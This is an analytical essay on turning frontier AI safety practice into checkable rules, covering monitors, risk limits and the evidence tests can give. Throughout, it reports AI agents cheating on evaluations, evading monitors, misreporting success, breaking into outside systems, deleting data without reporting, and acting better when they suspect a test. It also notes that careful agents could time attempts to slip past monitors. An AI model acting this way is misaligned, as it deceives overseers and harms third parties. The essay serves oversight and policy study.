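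STPA doesn't estimate how likely an accident is, and its results depend on the analysts' imagination. Few teams would have thought of agents leaving notes for one another, but the requirement about approved addresses would have blocked the notes anyway. When a system can choose among countless actions, rules about what it can reach will probably work better than a list of what it might do.

### Training data and training runs

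Developers already know how to record where data came from and how to filter out dangerous subjects. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models (biological models whose weights anyone can download) was effective and selective, but that its effects might not survive further training by someone else. A rule should therefore require developers to report the share of dangerous material the filter missed and the share of harmless material it removed. It should also require a new test after any further training.

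Deliberate tampering is harder to rule out. Work by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in 2025 suggested that planting harmful examples in training data may be easier than experts had believed. A dataset record that shows where each document came from doesn't show that the document is harmless.

The entry has to cover the training run as well as the data. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, often with tools and a working computer, and receives rewards for success. For safety purposes this resembles AISI's test, so the American practices apply to both training and testing. The developer would need to log each change to the rewards, because rewarding a model for finishing difficult tasks may also teach it to finish them by forbidden means.

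### Writing down how a model should behave

Training also needs a description of how the model should act. Several developers publish one, known as a behaviour specification. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. Such a document typically sets out whose instructions take priority when the developer, a business customer and a user disagree, lists some things the model must never do, and gives guidance for cases that no instruction covers. Staff can use it to write training examples and grade the model's answers, and outsiders can use it to tell defects from intended behaviour.

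Nobody has worked out how to make such a specification complete. It could forbid deceiving strangers to finish a task, which would cover the worst of what happened in July, but it can't list every other route an agent might find. A general rule to stay within the task leaves the model to work out where the task ends, and AISI's agents had been given an internet connection to use. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise "explicit or implicit" policies or controls. That definition covers the July case, but two assessors could easily disagree about which policies were implicit.

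Instructions can also conflict. Developers want agents that keep trying when they meet obstacles, but AISI named persistence as one cause of the incident. A specification has to define when an agent should stop trying, preferably with examples. This part at least can be tested by setting a task that has no permitted solution. The agent passes if it stops and reports that it is stuck.

A larger problem is that training a model towards a specification does not guarantee that the model follows it. In September AISI found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models. A codified method could require the developer to measure how often a model breaks each important clause of the specification in situations it was not trained on, and to publish the rates.

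Even a good rate would not replace containment. AISI (2026) concluded in a later investigation that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and the Australian guidance cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. So far, the companies have chosen the values in a specification. Agreement on a few clauses about control, such as not resisting shutdown, seems easier to reach than agreement on a model's whole character.

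### Testing before training ends

Developers save copies of a model, known as checkpoints, during training, so a rule can require tests each time training uses a further set amount of computing. The practical side of testing is fairly mature. In June AISI released an Engineering Playbook, an open guide to running reproducible tests with containment that matches the risk. A month later an international network of government AI institutes, with ten members including the EU, the United States and Japan, completed its first guidance on good practice, as AISI reported in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

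The effort required of testers is harder to specify. Standard tests cap how much computing an agent may use, and a higher cap can reveal abilities that a lower one hides. The rule should therefore set the cap and require some runs with a higher one to check whether scores are still rising. It also has to allow for further training, since a model just below a threshold at one checkpoint may be above it days later. A safety margin would help, but only experience with earlier models can show how wide it should be.

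The evidence needs to include full transcripts as well as scores, because someone reading only the scores could mistake a successful cheat for a real ability. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Safety research also faces the broader problem of how far to trust even carefully run tests.

### Making one clause about internal agents testable

On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed controls on internal deployment, training and containment among the gaps in Britain's approach to AI (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). Rules to fill these gaps would need to be specific, because almost any company could claim to comply with one that said only "Monitor internal agents appropriately."

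The clause must specify which agents it applies to. It should cover any agent that is built on a covered model and can run code or reach a network, including during training and tests. The clause must also specify what the monitor should detect. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring mentions mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and the pursuit of unsanctioned strategies. To recognise any of these, a monitor needs a written account of what the agent is supposed to be doing.

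"Appropriately" leaves two numbers unspecified, for speed and reliability. AISI responded quickly to the alert, ending all the runs and isolating the machines within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI would have passed a clause that timed the response from the alert, so the method has to time it from when the agent acts.

To measure the monitor's reliability, the company can stage violations and count how many the monitor misses. If the monitor's true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent violations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it does catch them all, the company can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*. Showing a miss rate below 1% at that confidence therefore takes about 300 staged violations with no misses.

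The finished clause could read:

> Before an agent built on a covered model can run code or reach a network, including during training and testing, the developer must connect it to a monitor that records every command, message and network request. The monitor must block actions on the prohibited list before they take effect and alert the duty officer within ten minutes of any other action outside the agent's written task. Every three months, and before a more capable model comes into use, people who did not build the monitor must stage 300 new violations amid ordinary work. If the monitor misses any, agents lose network access until it passes a fresh test. The head of security signs all results, including failures, and keeps the logs for two years.

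An outsider could check every sentence of this clause. It lets the company design the monitor, which helps because, as AISI warns, some of the most useful monitoring methods could degrade as AI develops.

Even a monitor that misses only one violation in a thousand, a tenth of the 1% target, would fail this test about a quarter of the time. Companies would be tempted to repeat the test until they passed, so the clause requires new violations for each retest and a record of failures. Monitoring engineers can't decide alone whether 1% is low enough, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable.

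The arithmetic also assumes that the staged violations resemble real ones. A monitor that catches 300 clumsy attempts might still miss a careful one. A team at AISI already has some expertise in making convincing attempts, because it has been attacking frontier companies' internal monitors to find their weaknesses.

Someone also has to inspect the logs. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that auditors with access to technical records can give better assurance, but each additional person with access adds a security risk. In-house auditors reduce that risk but are less independent. For logs this sensitive, a reasonable compromise might be for in-house auditors to do the routine checks and outside auditors to re-examine a random sample on the company's premises.

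### Protecting the weights and the test environment

Security engineers have long known how to limit access, log who copies a file and stage mock break-ins, but it is difficult to get every developer to do these things. RAND notes that some companies have made voluntary security commitments, but that competitive pressure and inconsistent approaches raise doubts about self-regulation. It also warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and shut out small firms. A codified method could ease that burden by basing security requirements on the danger of the model instead of the size of the company.

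The newer difficulty is that the model itself may breach security. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to look for channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. They also advise building defences on the expectation that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". In an April experiment, AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and took steps to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

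The Australian guidance adds requirements for credentials that expire quickly and emergency shutdown procedures that staff have tested, both of which are easy to check. Several of the American practices are less firm, with qualifications such as "where possible". A method could keep that flexibility and still be checkable if it required the developer to log each exception, the reason for it and the date it ends.

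### Releases that no one can reverse

A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the filters, block a user or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, and the company can't recall the copies. The Commons committee listed the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release as another gap.

Publishing weights therefore calls for different evidence. Testers should assume that someone will remove the safeguards and train the model further for a harmful purpose, and measure what the model can do afterward. They already know how to do this training, but not how to be sure that an attacker with more time would get no further. The protein-model result shows why this testing matters even when the developer filtered out dangerous knowledge at the start.

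The method could also require a developer to offer a model from its own computers for some months, and watch how people misused it, before publishing the weights. But this delay would hold back researchers who need the weights to study or adapt the model, and would achieve little if a rival had already published the weights of an equally capable one. The developer could make that argument in its safety case.

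A method that bound only the developers of closed models would give society perhaps half a year to prepare for any given ability before open-weight models had it too. In July AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

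### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, the developer continues to monitor for misuse and can draw on long practice in detecting fraud and spam. The method must also specify when to test the model again. This should include when the model is given a new tool or allowed to work for longer, since these changes can matter as much as retraining.

Incident reporting depends on the definition of an incident. If a rule counts only actual harm, an event like AISI's, in which the maintainer refused the code, might never be reported to the authorities. NIST, NSA and CISA solve this by defining control incidents by what the agent did, whether or not it affected anyone outside, and by including near misses, in which an incident was reasonably foreseeable or imminent but did not occur. Their definition excludes actions that an attacker induced, for example through hidden instructions on a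 web page. Those can still count as ordinary cybersecurity incidents, so a full method would need both categories.

CSIS reports that the RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, whereas SB 53 and the EU's code set different deadlines according to severity. Tiered deadlines make sense, but they require a way to score severity, which the American agencies list as future work. Developers could start with a few plain criteria, such as whether the agent reached outside systems, tried to conceal its actions, or stopped only because a person happened to notice. The July incident meets all three, although it caused no known harm.

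Engineers can reconstruct what happened from logs, as they do after any computer break-in, but explaining why a model acted as it did is newer work. AISI and Anthropic each analysed the alignment failures behind the July incident. Such an analysis needs the exact model version, the prompts and the agent's written reasoning, so the rule should require the developer to preserve them before anyone shuts down the machines.

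### Stopping and starting again

Ending a run is technically simple, and developers can resume training from a saved checkpoint, so a pause mainly delays the work and leaves chips idle. Deciding who may order a pause is harder. The duty officer should be able to stop an agent or a training run without asking anyone, and should face no penalty for a false alarm. AISI stopped all related tests on 28 July and cut its own staff's access to the most capable models.

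The decision to restart should rest with someone else, who does not depend on the project's success, and the conditions for restarting should be set before an emergency. AISI wrote its three conditions after it had stopped, and resumed most testing about nine weeks later, before publishing its investigation into why the model had misbehaved. Resuming then was defensible because the new controls were meant to work whatever the model's motives. Doing the same would be harder for a company to justify with agents that write its code. The company wants them to have real access to its systems, so it cannot contain them as tightly as a model in a test, and it has more need to know the cause before it lets them resume.

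All of this assumes the developer is willing to stop. The Commons committee listed a "power to stop" among the things Britain still lacked.

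## How safe is safe enough, and how could a limit be written?

A monitor that misses one forbidden action in a hundred may be good enough for an agent that tidies spreadsheets but far too weak for one that can break into a power grid. To tell these cases apart, a method needs to state a risk tolerance, which is the greatest likelihood and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept. Without one, a developer could keep finding hazards, running tests and adding safeguards with no clear point at which it had done enough or had to stop.

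In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) imagine a company accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon by following a model's instructions. They argue for setting such a limit in advance because once a company has its results, it has strong incentives to call them acceptable. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put "Define the harms and acceptable risks" first in its list of gaps.

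### Four ways to write a limit

The writers of a method could express the limit as a number, a capability threshold, a hazard scale or a ban. With invented wording, a limit on cyberattacks might read:

| Form | Example | What someone has to measure | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical risk limit | The yearly chance that our models cause a national blackout must stay below 1 in 50,000. | The probability of the blackout | How to estimate it |
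| Capability threshold | A model that can break into a well-defended grid operator unaided needs stronger safeguards before anyone uses it. | Performance on tests | How much risk remains once the safeguards are in place |
| Hazard scale | Models at level 3 need live monitoring. Models at level 4 also need an isolated network and two people to approve each use. | The model's level, and whether the safeguards exist | Whether each level's safeguards are enough |
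| Ban | Nobody may build a model that can disable a national grid unaided. | Whether a model has the ability, or soon will | How to find out before building it |

Only the numerical limit makes explicit how much risk is acceptable. Whoever writes one of the other rules has also made that judgement, but does not have to reveal it.

### What nuclear power and aviation accept

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare limits used in several hazardous industries. They report that American nuclear operators must show that the chance of core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and begins to melt, is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The chance of a large radioactive release must be below 1 in a million. A hundred reactors that only just met the first limit would suffer core damage about once a century. According to Koessler and colleagues, the American regulator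 also uses such figures less directly, consulting its safety goals when deciding whether plants need new general requirements.

According to Koessler and colleagues, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour in American aviation. A fleet flying 50 million hours a year at that rate would have one such failure every 20 years. If the airlines doubled their flying, they could have twice as many failures and still meet the limit. A limit per task or per model would likewise allow more failures as AI use grew, and AI use is growing much faster than air travel ever did.

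British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those figures, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It can stop adding safeguards only when the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Behrens and Özcan add that this duty matters more in Britain than the numbers do, and that the regulator judges each plant individually.

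A plain limit gives a company no reason to reduce risk further once it meets the limit. A duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) corrects this, but Koessler and colleagues note that critics find ALARP vague and blame it for excessive caution and for stifling innovation.

### Adding up the harm

To compare a model with a numerical limit, an analyst can list the ways it could cause harm, multiply the probability of each by its severity, and add the results:

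R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here *p* is the yearly probability of a scenario and *s* is the harm it would do, measured for example in deaths. Suppose an attack on hospitals has a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and would kill 50 people, while an engineered epidemic has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 and would kill a million. The first adds 0.5 expected deaths a year and the second adds 10. A company that spent most of its safety budget on hospital attacks because they are more likely would be working on the smaller risk. Koessler and colleagues list this kind of comparison as an advantage of risk limits, though they point out that a company could make it using risk estimates alone.

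Ten deaths every year and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a million deaths give the same expected number of deaths, but a society might reasonably fear the second more, since it could be much harder to recover from. Regulators therefore more often set several limits, each pairing a probability with a severity, and allow a lower frequency for accidents that kill more people. However the expected number is calculated, it leaves out any scenario that nobody has thought of.

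Some AI companies have quantified the severity of harm. xAI's framework refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, and OpenAI's defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies expressed its risk tolerance as probability times severity or documented how it had chosen that tolerance.

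Nobody can measure a yearly probability directly from a model, so companies have to use the paired measurements that Stelling and colleagues recommend instead. One, the key risk indicator, measures danger, for example by how often the model succeeds in an attack exercise. The other, the key control indicator, measures how well a safeguard works, for example by how often people get past a filter. The company should be able to show that the levels it sets for the two keep the risk within its tolerance. None of the frameworks did this convincingly, and none set a numerical target for the safeguards on a deployed model, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed.

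### A worked limit

Suppose a society accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that AI causes a particular catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity for a week. All the figures here are invented.

1. Five developers share the allowance equally. Each may contribute a yearly chance of 1/10,000 ÷ 5, which is 2 in 100,000.
2. Each developer has 1,000 hazardous opportunities a year, meaning occasions when one of its agents could start the catastrophe. Each opportunity may therefore end in catastrophe with a chance of at most 2/100,000 ÷ 1,000, or 2 in 100 million.
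3. For an opportunity to end in catastrophe, the agent must try the harmful action, the monitor must miss it, and the electricity company's defences must fail. If these happen 1 time in 10,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 50 respectively, the combined chance is 2 in 100 million, and the developer just meets its limit.

In the third step, the rate at which the agent tries the action is a risk indicator, and the monitor's miss rate is a control indicator. If a new model tries the action once in 1,000 opportunities, the monitor can miss at most 1 attempt in 1,000. The monitor that was adequate for the previous model would miss attempts at ten times the allowed rate.

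Multiplying the three rates is valid only if each rate is for cases where the earlier failures have already happened. A tester who measures the monitor on random violations will get the wrong rate for an agent that waits until the monitor is likely to miss it. If the monitor misses half of those attempts, the chance per opportunity rises to 1 in a million, fifty times the limit.

The result also depends on what counts as an opportunity. If a developer's agents have a million opportunities a year instead of a thousand, the allowance for each falls to 2 in 100 billion. Even the allowance for a thousand opportunities is far lower than anyone could plausibly demonstrate by staging violations and counting how many are missed.

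Someone must also keep track of the total risk. If every company set its own limit at 2 in 100,000, society's risk would depend on how many companies there were. Five would bring the total to 1 in 10,000, and a sixth would either push it higher or require the other five to cut their limits by a sixth. The risk from published weights would count toward the total for as long as copies existed, even though their developer could no longer control the safeguards. Even if the total stayed at 1 in 10,000 a year, it would add up to about 1 in 100 over a century.

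### When nobody knows the probabilities

The most obvious objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows what numbers to use. Nuclear engineers can combine the failure rates of pumps and valves that have run for decades, but AI developers have no comparable record of how often models deceive their operators, and the models change every few months. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates are "still highly unreliable", and add that AI's many uses make the ways it could cause harm especially hard to identify.

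They therefore use the limits for different purposes. A company would first choose a risk limit. It would then model a few important routes to harm and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit without added safeguards. That level would help it choose a capability threshold, which would be the main trigger for decisions. Risk estimates could inform a decision to release a model but not settle it, and would count for more if they became more reliable.

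This is a sensible way to act now, but the company still needs a risk estimate to decide where to set the threshold. It does make that estimate earlier, when there is less pressure to get a particular answer.

Rough estimates can also be enough to show whether a model meets a limit. If analysts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 5,000, the model exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000 anywhere in that range. The judgment is harder when the range includes the limit. If nine experts estimate 1 in a million and a tenth estimates 1 in 100, the median is well within the limit, but the average is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. A written limit therefore has to specify which figure counts, and the developer shouldn't be able to choose after seeing both.

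The British ALARP duty could also help, because a regulator can judge whether the next safeguard is worth its cost without knowing the total risk. The regulator does need some idea of how much the safeguard would reduce it. Under such a duty, a company with a model like Astra could decline to copy OpenAI's extra monitoring only by showing that the cost was grossly out of proportion to the harm it would prevent.

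### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Capability thresholds avoid some of this uncertainty, but risk depends on more than a model's abilities. Koessler and colleagues list other factors, including how many people want to misuse the model, what resources they have, and how well society has prepared.

A threshold that ignores these factors can be too strict or too lax. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues thought that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause a catastrophe and neglected how likely it was to do so, which can make thresholds too strict. Thresholds can also become too lax as the world changes. Stelling and colleagues scored ten of the twelve frameworks at 10% or less for monitoring outside changes, such as attackers becoming more skilled. Companies also set the thresholds for different dangers separately, so they may unknowingly tolerate far more risk from one than from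 another.

Koessler and colleagues reply that ability is an imperfect proxy but a better one than training compute, which they would use only to pick out models for closer examination. Deriving the threshold from a risk limit would answer more of the objection, provided the developer published its assumptions and revisited them. In the worked example, the developer assumed that the electricity company's defences would fail 1 time in 50. Only the electricity company can check that figure, and if the defences began to fail more often, the developer would have to tighten the limit on the agent even though the model had not changed.

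### Hazard levels set by government

A hazard scale has several thresholds and prescribes safeguards for each. Anthropic's early AI Safety Levels were one such scale, set by a company. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, proposes that the government set the scale, modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories.

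Under the proposal, NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and agencies responsible for defence, intelligence, national security and health would agree on risk levels and the safeguards for each. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months, along with a plan for implementing it. Federal examiners working inside the companies would then check whether each model's safeguards matched its risk. In China, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), guidance from the country's cybersecurity standards committee (National Technical Committee 260), also has an appendix of principles for grading AI risks.

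With a common scale, two companies with equally dangerous models would need the same safeguards. An examiner could check for those safeguards without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, which is a considerable advantage while such estimates are so poor. The agencies would still need to have in mind how much risk they would tolerate when deciding which safeguards were enough for each level, and they ought to publish that tolerance.

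The comparison with microbes is imperfect because a model can become more dangerous when someone gives it a new tool or more computing time, whereas a pathogen's properties are fairly stable. The agencies would need to grade the model together with its tools and permissions, and someone would have to grade it again when those changed.

Six months also looks optimistic for loss of control. Stelling and colleagues found that companies typically offered open research directions for this danger instead of working safeguards. The agencies could find that they had no adequate safeguards to prescribe for the highest level, in which case they should enter a ban.

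### Placing capabilities off limits

Some American lawmakers want to start with a ban on artificial superintelligence, usually understood as AI that far exceeds human ability at almost everything. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a September bill that would permanently prohibit it and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) is more cautious. A heading calls for legal limits on developing and using the most dangerous capabilities, but the summary asks only for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to place them off limits. The paper is firmer about AI that carries out AI research. It wants governments to set graduated boundaries that would preserve research people direct with AI's help, and would tighten as systems became more capable and independent. It also wants legislators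 to create emergency powers in advance. These would begin with demands for more information and testing, and could extend to restricting a developer's computing power or "permitting stronger public control".

A ban requires someone to define the forbidden ability and test for it, but not to calculate an acceptable probability of catastrophe. A developer might not discover that a model has the ability until after training it, so a ban on building such models would have to take effect at some lower level of ability, with a margin for surprises. It would also forbid useful work. Koessler and colleagues point out that a model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins.

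Banning an activity is probably more practical than banning an ability. Microsoft's main worry is AI driving successive rounds of its own improvement "without meaningful human oversight". An inspector could check whether people had reviewed and approved each round, although the law would have to define a meaningful review. Someone could break either kind of ban, so neither would reduce the risk to zero.

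### Who has the right to decide

Machine learning experts can help estimate how likely a model is to help an attacker and how many people the attack would kill. These are questions of fact, even though the answers are uncertain. How much of that risk to accept in return for new medicines or cheaper software is a value judgement, and their expertise gives them no special authority to make it.

Koessler and colleagues identify three value judgements in any limit: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty. Fairness can also matter. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons, although expected deaths alone would not justify the difference.

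Frontier AI companies currently estimate the risk and decide whether to accept it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has a section on determining which systemic risks are acceptable. Critics object that a company is a biased judge, since it earns the revenue from a release while outsiders bear much of the harm. The companies have done little to address this objection, and Stelling and colleagues gave nearly all of them zero for seeking outside guidance on their risk tolerances.

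Committing to a limit in advance removes one opportunity for bias but, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge, it gives the company a stronger motive to produce a low estimate of risk. Even if the limit were public, someone independent would therefore need to check the company's estimate.

Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and firms must prove that they meet the definition. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to set limits for AI as well. The November proposal would give that role to federal agencies. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wants the American government to define the "safe frontier", according to Giella (2026) in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*. Under a draft American bill from June, *The Great American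 AI Act* (2026), licensed auditors would assess whether a developer's measures achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Unless a legislature or an agency fixed those levels, the auditors would be making the value judgement themselves.

Companies can also influence a limit that the government sets. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, thinks Microsoft's proposals look like an attempt to shut out smaller rivals. In the worked example, a rule that divided the whole allowance among the five existing developers would shut out a sixth. This is a good reason to scrutinise how a government shares out the risk, but not to let each company choose its own limit.

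The public seems to want someone other than the companies to decide. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI and 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Support for guardrails doesn't show how much risk people would accept, or for what benefits. Koessler and colleagues suggest finding this out through public consultation, citing the American nuclear regulator's work on its safety goals in 1983.

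## What evidence can safety research supply?

Once a government or company has set a limit, someone has to check whether a model stays within it. Researchers can test what a model can do and how it behaves, read the reasoning it writes as it works, examine its internal workings, and sometimes prove mathematical facts about the software around it. In most of this work, results that reveal a danger are more informative than results that don't. If a model breaks into a well-defended network, testers know it is capable of that. If it fails, it may be incapable, but the testers may also have equipped it badly, or it may not have used its full ability.

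### Tests of dangerous abilities

AISI's newest cyber range, Zero Energy, simulates a company network. Its designers reviewed the network's security and left no deliberate way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models on the range with the cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

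Twelve successes in twelve runs show, with 95% confidence, that the model succeeds at least 78% of the time under those conditions. The conditions were favorable, since nobody was defending the network and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. Even so, a few runs like these are enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability.

Cheating can inflate the scores. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the testing system's own files. The strictest warnings cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when the instructions were stricter.

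Testers can't safely let anyone build a biological weapon, so they often rely on written questions, which don't measure manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a randomised laboratory trial. The researchers gave 153 novices tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. About half could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

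That result is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because only about nine people finished in total and the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have cut the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The trial supports the claim that those models did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory, but not the same claim about trained biologists or models released since.

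A model might also score low because it underperformed on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats this as a separate question in its assessment of chemical and biological risk.

### Tests of behaviour

Tests of a model's abilities don't show what it will do when nobody has asked for harm. In December the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that measures, among other things, how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the company repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

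| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be due to chance, but the test is worse at judging a model near a limit. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so if a rule capped cheating at 5%, the test could not establish whether the model complied. Repeating the same scenarios would not help much, because a repeat adds less information than a new scenario.

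The measured cheating rate also depends on the scenarios. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes another benchmark, still in development, on which Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10%. The two models tied on Gray Swan's benchmark. A rule setting a maximum cheating rate would therefore have to name the test, and developers could then train their models to pass it. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to make that harder.

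Researchers can also study real work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents severely evaded a monitor in about 2% of sessions and severely misrepresented their success in about another 2%. Some falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. Studying real sessions avoids the artificial conditions of a test, but it reveals misbehaviour only after the agent has acted.

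### What a clean record proves

The bound for a monitor's miss rate, 3/*n* with 95% confidence, applies equally to a model that completes *n* independent trials without a failure. It comes from finding the failure rate *p* at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

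To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 trials, a tester needs 30,000 trials without a failure. The worked example of a risk limit allowed each developer 2 catastrophes in 100 million hazardous opportunities, which would take 150 million failure-free trials to demonstrate. If each trial took ten minutes and the developer ran 10,000 at a time, testing would take three and a half months, longer than some models remain the newest. A single failure would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, and the developer would need nearly 240 million trials.

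Testing each barrier separately takes far fewer trials. It would take 30,000 clean trials to show that the agent's attempts were within their allowance, 300 for the monitor's misses and 150 for the failures of the electricity company's defences. But the tester would then be only about 86% confident that all three were within their allowances.

AI companies do hold records on the scale of 150 million. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cyber tests, or one per 47,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts brought the total to four, or one per 120 million. The smaller group is the better guide to what happens when a model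 has the opportunity. The first search missed the fourth incident because it overlooked some transcripts with internet access, which shows why a run should count towards a clean record only if someone would have noticed a failure in it.

### When a model suspects a test

The 3/*n* bound assumes that a model behaves the same way in trials as in real use, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, AISI found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

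In the worst case, a model would behave perfectly whenever it suspected it was being tested, so only the 4% of runs without that suspicion would be useful. A developer would then need 25 times as many clean trials, 3.75 billion instead of 150 million. If the model recognised every test, no number of trials would be enough.

But a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does, so the size of the effect on its behaviour matters more than the 96%. In one experiment, peralice put Fable 5.2 in a scenario where it tended to cheat, then added one line telling it that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative, but any developer could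 run the same comparison on a larger scale.

Anthropic has measured its models' suspicion of being tested more thoroughly than the effect of that suspicion on their behavior. A judge using readings from inside Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved without that awareness, or even whether it would have behaved better or worse.

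Without that estimate, people can explain the same improvement differently. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated.

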